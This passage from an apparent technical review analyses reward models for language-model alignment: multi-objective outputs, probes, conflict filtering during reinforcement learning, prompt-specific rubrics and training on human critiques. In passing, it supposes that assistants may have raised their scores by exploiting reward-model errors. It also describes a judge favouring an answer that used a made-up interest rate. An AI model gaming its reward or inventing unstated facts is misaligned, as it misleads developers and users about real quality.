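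The method uses comparisons labelled for individual objectives as well as overall labels. The weighting step needed 15 of these comparisons for safety and five for each of the other objectives in the table. They account for much of the improvement over the single score, since random directions with the same comparisons also beat it by a wide margin on Gemma.

PCA barely uses the overall labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair turns z into −z, but this doesn't change the directions, because they come from the average of z multiplied by its own transpose, where the two minus signs cancel. (Luo and colleagues also subtract the average of z first, which gives the labels some influence.) PCA finds how responses tend to differ, but identifying which differences matter takes a few labels for the objective. The experiment therefore better supports the claim that a few separate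 labels can be enough than the claim that none are needed.

The directions also have no names, and Luo and colleagues did not inspect the thousands they obtained. Each direction's sign is arbitrary, so one that separates safe from dangerous answers could score either kind higher until labelled examples determine the sign. Because PCA ranks directions by how much responses vary along them, a rare difference, such as a fatal dose in an otherwise normal medical answer, might not appear among the first 100. The directions also have no score at which an answer becomes unsafe, whereas the Peking team's cost model does. Luo and colleagues warn that they can't control what each direction means and that some could capture harmful preferences.

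### Do the outputs measure what their names say?

A developer who increases the weight on a "correctness" output expects more correct answers. RewardBench doesn't test this.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze reward models and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict separate labels from each model's internal representation of a response. The labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and from HelpSteer for its five attributes. If the probe can predict the labels for an objective, the model must contain some information about that objective, even if it was trained only on overall comparisons.

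No reward model ranked near the top on all six objectives. For harmlessness, accuracy on a two-way test ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%, so some popular reward models seem to represent hardly anything about harm. The results for the other objectives are harder to interpret. For complexity, several unrelated models scored exactly 90.9%, as they would if their probes always gave the more common answer.

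A successful probe doesn't show that the reward model uses the information the probe detects. It also can't tell two objectives apart if their labels are too similar. HelpSteer's correctness ratings closely follow its helpfulness ratings, so a correctness probe could do well by detecting helpfulness.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train an assistant. Probe accuracy on an objective correlated above 0.8 with the assistant's performance on that objective. But more data and larger models probably improved everything at once, so the correlations don't show that the probes picked out the right objective.

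To find out how one quality of a response affects its score, one has to change that quality and leave the rest alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to do this, for example by rewriting a negative film review as a positive one. But GPT-4o also changes other things, such as correcting typos. *RATE* therefore has it rewrite the positive version back to negative, and compares the scores of the two rewritten versions. Both have corrected typos, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

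They checked the method by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. A simple comparison suggested that an opening vowel lowered the reward model's score, while the double rewrite correctly showed almost no effect. For leading reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple comparisons did. Much of the apparent bias towards long answers may come from long answers being better in other ways.

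This casts doubt on ArmoRM's correction for verbosity, which removes all correlation with length, even where longer answers score higher because they are better. Reber and colleagues found a similar problem in another reward model whose developers had tried to reduce its length bias. The bias had fallen less than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalize complexity.

The double rewrite could also test ArmoRM's individual outputs. Correcting the errors in a response should raise the correctness output and leave the complexity output roughly unchanged. Reber and colleagues measured only total scores, so this test remains to be done.

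Some indirect evidence suggests that ArmoRM's outputs differ. *reward-lens* (2026) identified the ten internal components that contributed most to each of four objectives. The overlap between objectives was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, where 1 means identical sets, and 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, a reward model with a single output. However, using different components doesn't guarantee that each output measures the objective it is named for. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* also reports that even separate models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness had an overlap of about 50% between their most important neurons.

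### When several rewards train one assistant

Even if all of a reward model's outputs were accurate, training one language model on all of them would still be a problem. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the language model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A response's advantage is the standardized difference between its score and that average. A recent variant, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds the advantages together.

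Opposite advantages then cancel. If instructions for opening the neighbour's lock have an advantage of +1 for usefulness and −1 for harmlessness, the total is zero, the same as for a response that is average on both. *GD²PO* proposes ignoring responses like this. Its strict version drops any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another. A softer version calculates

consistency = |sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values

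and drops responses below a threshold. Advantages of +1.5 and −0.5 with equal weights give 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.8 used for helpfulness and safety. The method also learns less from prompts where few responses survive.

The filter matters when a response's advantages conflict without cancelling exactly. Without it, the response with +1.5 for usefulness and −0.5 for harmlessness would have a total of +1.0, and training would make it more likely. A response whose advantages cancel exactly would have no influence on training even without the filter.

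In experiments with helpfulness and safety, the strict filter produced a higher average reward than GDPO, 5.70 versus 5.60 for a Qwen model and 5.81 versus 5.76 for a Llama model. Both objectives improved, but the scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, so the trained models could have raised them by exploiting the reward models' errors. When models learned to use software tools, with rewards for correctness and for longer reasoning, the strict filter improved correctness by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the best alternative. These gains are smaller than the typical variation between runs.

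In the tool-use task, some models had most of their conflicts early in training, but conflicts between helpfulness and safety in the other task persisted throughout.

Strict filtering has the same drawback as discarding conflicting pairs. Every remaining response is at least average on both rewards or at most average on both, so changing the weights can't change whether training encourages or discourages that response. A developer who wants a more cautious assistant would gain little by changing them.

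*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead separates the objectives inside the assistant, a language model with a shared body and one output head per objective. The user or developer sets the mix of heads when the model writes an answer, so changing the balance requires no new training. Each head still needs preference data for its own objective. On data where helpfulness and honesty conflicted, the helpfulness head gave the most helpful answers, the honesty head gave the most honest ones, and an equal mix fell in between.

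## Criteria written for each prompt

A fixed list of objectives has to suit every prompt, so it leaves out much of what matters for any particular one. For example, none of ArmoRM's 19 outputs measures whether an advert names the product. An alternative is to write a rubric, a short list of criteria for a single prompt, and have a language model judge the response on each one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. A user wants adverts for a product called Tips that tell people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B, and GPT-5 split their written reasons into four points, which amount to these criteria:

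| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the product | No | Yes | B |
| Avoids hashtags | No | Yes | B |
| Keeps each advert within 100 characters | No | Yes | B |
| Mentions playing in advance | Yes | No | A |
| **Final preference** | | | **B** |

This is a conflicting pair, but a fixed list would probably put most of these points under instruction-following and hide the conflict. Even criteria this specific require interpretation, since the user didn't say what the limit counted and response A would have met a limit of 100 words.

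Prompt-specific criteria became a training signal in 2025, when Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* used them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning for tasks where no program can check the answer. *OpenRubrics* (2025) then used a language model to write the criteria by comparing the chosen and rejected responses in existing preference data.

### Two models that learn to write criteria

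A generative reward model writes an evaluation before it picks the better response. Developers usually reward it only for picking correctly, so it can write a poor evaluation without penalty. Two papers describe attempts to supervise the evaluation as well. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model called STEP-GRM, and *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name. The papers share several authors, a pool of about 109,000 preference pairs, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that labelled the pairs, so they aren't independent evidence.

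The pairs cover conversation, mathematics and code, and already had overall labels. For STEP-GRM, the Qwen model wrote criteria for each pair, marked each criterion as favouring A, B or neither, and chose a winner. Training had three stages:

1. A small model, the probe, learned from 10,000 examples to compare two responses on one criterion.
2. The reward model learned to imitate 20,000 full evaluations.
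3. The reward model wrote its own evaluations of 5,000 pairs that it sometimes got wrong. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for naming the labelled winner and for agreeing with the probe on each criterion. An extra term in the loss nudged it towards the Qwen model's choice of criteria.

The probe has no access to the other criteria or the final choice, which prevents one verdict from influencing another. Suppose the reward model writes the four criteria for the adverts, favours B on all of them, and chooses B. If the probe favours A on the last criterion, the reward is 1 for the winner, 0.75 for the criteria and 0.2 for correct formatting, or 1.95. If the reward model had also favoured A on that criterion, the reward would have been 2.2. Training on the final verdict alone would reward both evaluations equally. But the probe was trained on the Qwen model's verdicts, so it probably repeats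 that model's consistent mistakes.

RightDiff splits the labelling into four queries:

1. List up to six differences between the responses, with quotations, and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. Turn the material differences into two to five rules and at most two looser principles, without seeing the full responses.
3. Compare the responses on each criterion, with ties allowed.
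4. Weigh the verdicts and choose a winner.

Hiding the responses in the second step is meant to stop the Qwen model from inventing criteria to justify a favourite. The responses are only partly hidden, because the list of differences describes and quotes both. The criteria also follow the same order of priority for every prompt. Accuracy comes first, safety fifth and creativity last, which would suit Ruth better than Tomas. Creativity counts only when the request is open-ended. A separate instruction ranks safe refusals above unsafe compliance.

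RightDiff was first trained to imitate 50,000 of these evaluations, then trained with rewards on 5,000 pairs. In the second stage, the reward was the share of the Qwen model's differences and criteria that RightDiff reproduced, as judged by another model, or zero if RightDiff chose the wrong winner. STEP-GRM, by contrast, can receive some reward for good criterion verdicts even when its final choice is wrong.

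Both papers compare their full method with reinforcement learning on final verdicts only, starting from the same imitation stage. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right winner on HelpSteer3 | Match with human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM | Imitation only | 83.1 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 30.2 |
| STEP-GRM | Then final verdicts only | 83.5 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 27.4 |
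| STEP-GRM | Then the full method | 85.3 | 74.0 | 76.7 | 35.3 |
| RightDiff | Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 |
| RightDiff | Then final verdicts only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 75.1 | 54.1 |
| RightDiff | Then the full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 79.6 |

On HelpSteer3, training only on final verdicts made both models better at picking the winner but worse at giving the reasons people gave. The full methods improved both abilities. STEP-GRM's verdicts on individual criteria were right 65.8% of the time, up from 54.3% when it was trained only on final verdicts. The last column isn't comparable between the papers, because RightDiff's test set included only pairs on which annotators agreed, and a model rewrote their reasons in RightDiff's format.

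The improvement in picking the preferred response is smaller, between 0.7 and 4.3 points on the two benchmarks, and neither paper gives margins of error. Some of the improvement may come from the extra guidance of a much larger model. Written criteria also don't always outperform plain scores. The larger version of STEP-GRM scored 87.2% on RewardBench, below ArmoRM's 90.4%, though it led ArmoRM by 8 points on RM-Bench, where style is more misleading.

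### The overall label decides which verdicts survive

Both projects discarded every evaluation whose winner contradicted the pair's existing overall label. *OpenRubrics* also filters its criteria for consistency with the label. Such filtering makes sense for the programming pairs, where someone deliberately put a bug in the losing program, so an evaluation that prefers that program is almost certainly wrong. But where people's priorities differ, the filter keeps only the new labels that agree with the old one.

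In the Moon stories example, Tomas's overall label favours B, which is charming but inaccurate. An evaluation that correctly finds A more accurate and puts accuracy first chooses A, so it is discarded. One that repeats Ines's mistake of judging B more accurate chooses B and is kept.

Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the labelling model judges accuracy correctly on 90 of them. It still chooses B on 18 of those 90 because it gives creativity more weight, and it chooses B on all 10 pairs where it misjudges accuracy. The filter keeps these 28 evaluations, so the share with a wrong accuracy verdict rises from 10% to 36%.

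Every set of verdicts that survives filtering leads to the overall label, so nobody can use the data to measure how often the criteria fail to explain people's choices. The discarded evaluations would be the interesting ones, because each contains a mistake by the labelling model, a mistake in the overall label, a missing criterion, or a difference in priorities, and a person could often tell which. Neither paper reports how many evaluations it discarded. Both give 109,000 as the number of pairs before filtering in the main text, but as the number after filtering in the appendix.

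RightDiff's labelling model at least didn't see the overall label. For pairs without human comments, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the label and told it to explain why the winner was better, so its reasons can't be used to detect a wrong label.

### Who writes the criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes the criteria. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The 1,147 response pairs are deliberately hard. In many, the worse response is longer or better formatted, so a judge that relies on length or formatting can do worse than chance.

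| Judge | No written criteria | Criteria written by the judge | Criteria written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. For example, one prompt reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human criteria required a response to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model's criteria covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that used a made-up rate of 3%. The gap was especially large for safety, where the human criteria raised one judge's accuracy from about 25% to 91%. Newer models may write better criteria, since the most recent of these judges is about a year old.

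People can also supply the weights. *Rubricon* (2026) describes how physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 collection of health conversations, and weighted each one by importance. Developers then don't have to estimate weights from overall choices, but the weights reflect what physicians think is important, which may not be what patients want.

It is less clear whether the writer of the criteria should see the responses first. RubricBench forbids it, to stop annotators from tailoring criteria to a favourite response. RightDiff argues that a preference often depends on a few differences that nobody could predict from the prompt. A case in RubricBench supports this argument: two responses about drinking water passed every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a new criterion of its own. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that yes/no checks may suit creative writing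 poorly, since its quality is a matter of degree.

### Do criterion verdicts match people's?

Language models agree fairly well with people on narrow yes/no questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model and two of the researchers agreed on 89.3% of 664 verdicts (kappa 0.76). *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and people, close to the 88.9% between two people. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts agreed with a model on 79.4% of verdicts (kappa 0.59).

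These kappas are well above the 0.23 to 0.38 for crowdworkers' comparisons in *Safe RLHF*. Specific questions probably produce more agreement, but some of them are trivial, which also raises the average.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a hard set of the verdicts on which four model judges repeatedly disagreed. On this set, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped produce the reference labels. Those labels are also imperfect, matching people's verdicts on 85% of a sample of 160 from the easy and hard sets.

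Longer tasks are also difficult to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in models' verdicts on research reports and programming work, even with advanced judges. Clearer wording doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the criteria made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. A project that checks its criteria only by comparing several models' verdicts could therefore miss a mistake that all the models make.

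### Right winner, wrong reason

In the advert example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both correctly chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's emoji and its heading, which labelled the adverts as under 100 characters, but it never checked their length. It found none of the annotators' four points, while o3 found three. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 40% of people's reasons.

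Lai and colleagues studied whether such differences affect assistants trained with reward models. Two generative reward models picked the right winner about equally often on HelpSteer3, with 74.7% accuracy for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B. But RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference in 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The assistant trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

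Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, the assistants' performance correlated at 0.95 with how often the reward model chose correctly for the right reason, and at 0.37 with how often it chose correctly for any reason. They tested only a handful of reward models, so RRM-32B's collapse may account for much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, and humans checked only 53 cases.

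A model's reason can be good despite a mismatch. HelpSteer3's annotators wrote only a sentence or two and could easily have left out a valid point. People's stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, participants defended responses they had rejected.

### Human critiques as labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train on the human critiques directly. NVIDIA had already tried teaching a model to imitate annotators' reasons, which slightly lowered its accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead let the reward model write its own critique and use the human one to grade it. GPT-5-mini extracts the main points of both critiques and measures their overlap with F1, which combines two shares:

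F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a person makes four points and the model makes five, three of which match, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final choice, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5, and nothing for a wrong choice, regardless of the quality of its critique. On 49 hand-checked cases, comparing the model's critique with a human one correctly identified whether it was sound 86% of the time. Asking GPT-5-mini directly, without a human critique for comparison, was correct only 49% of the time.

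Most preference data have no critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus by training on the pairs that have them. This model has to keep learning as the reward model trains, because the reward model's critiques change. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

With otherwise identical training, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) Accuracy on LitBench's stories hardly changed, from 65.4% to 65.8%. The effect on assistants was larger. On average, four model judges preferred the assistant trained with the critique-based reward model in 52.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the final-verdict model in 39.4%. The preferred assistant's answers were shorter, so a bias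 toward longer answers doesn't explain the result.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also used annotators' reasons in training, and their assistant scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with a final-verdict reward model. They attribute the gain to the reward model having to check details such as word limits and required elements to give the right reasons. The assistant may therefore have become better at following a creative brief without becoming more creative.
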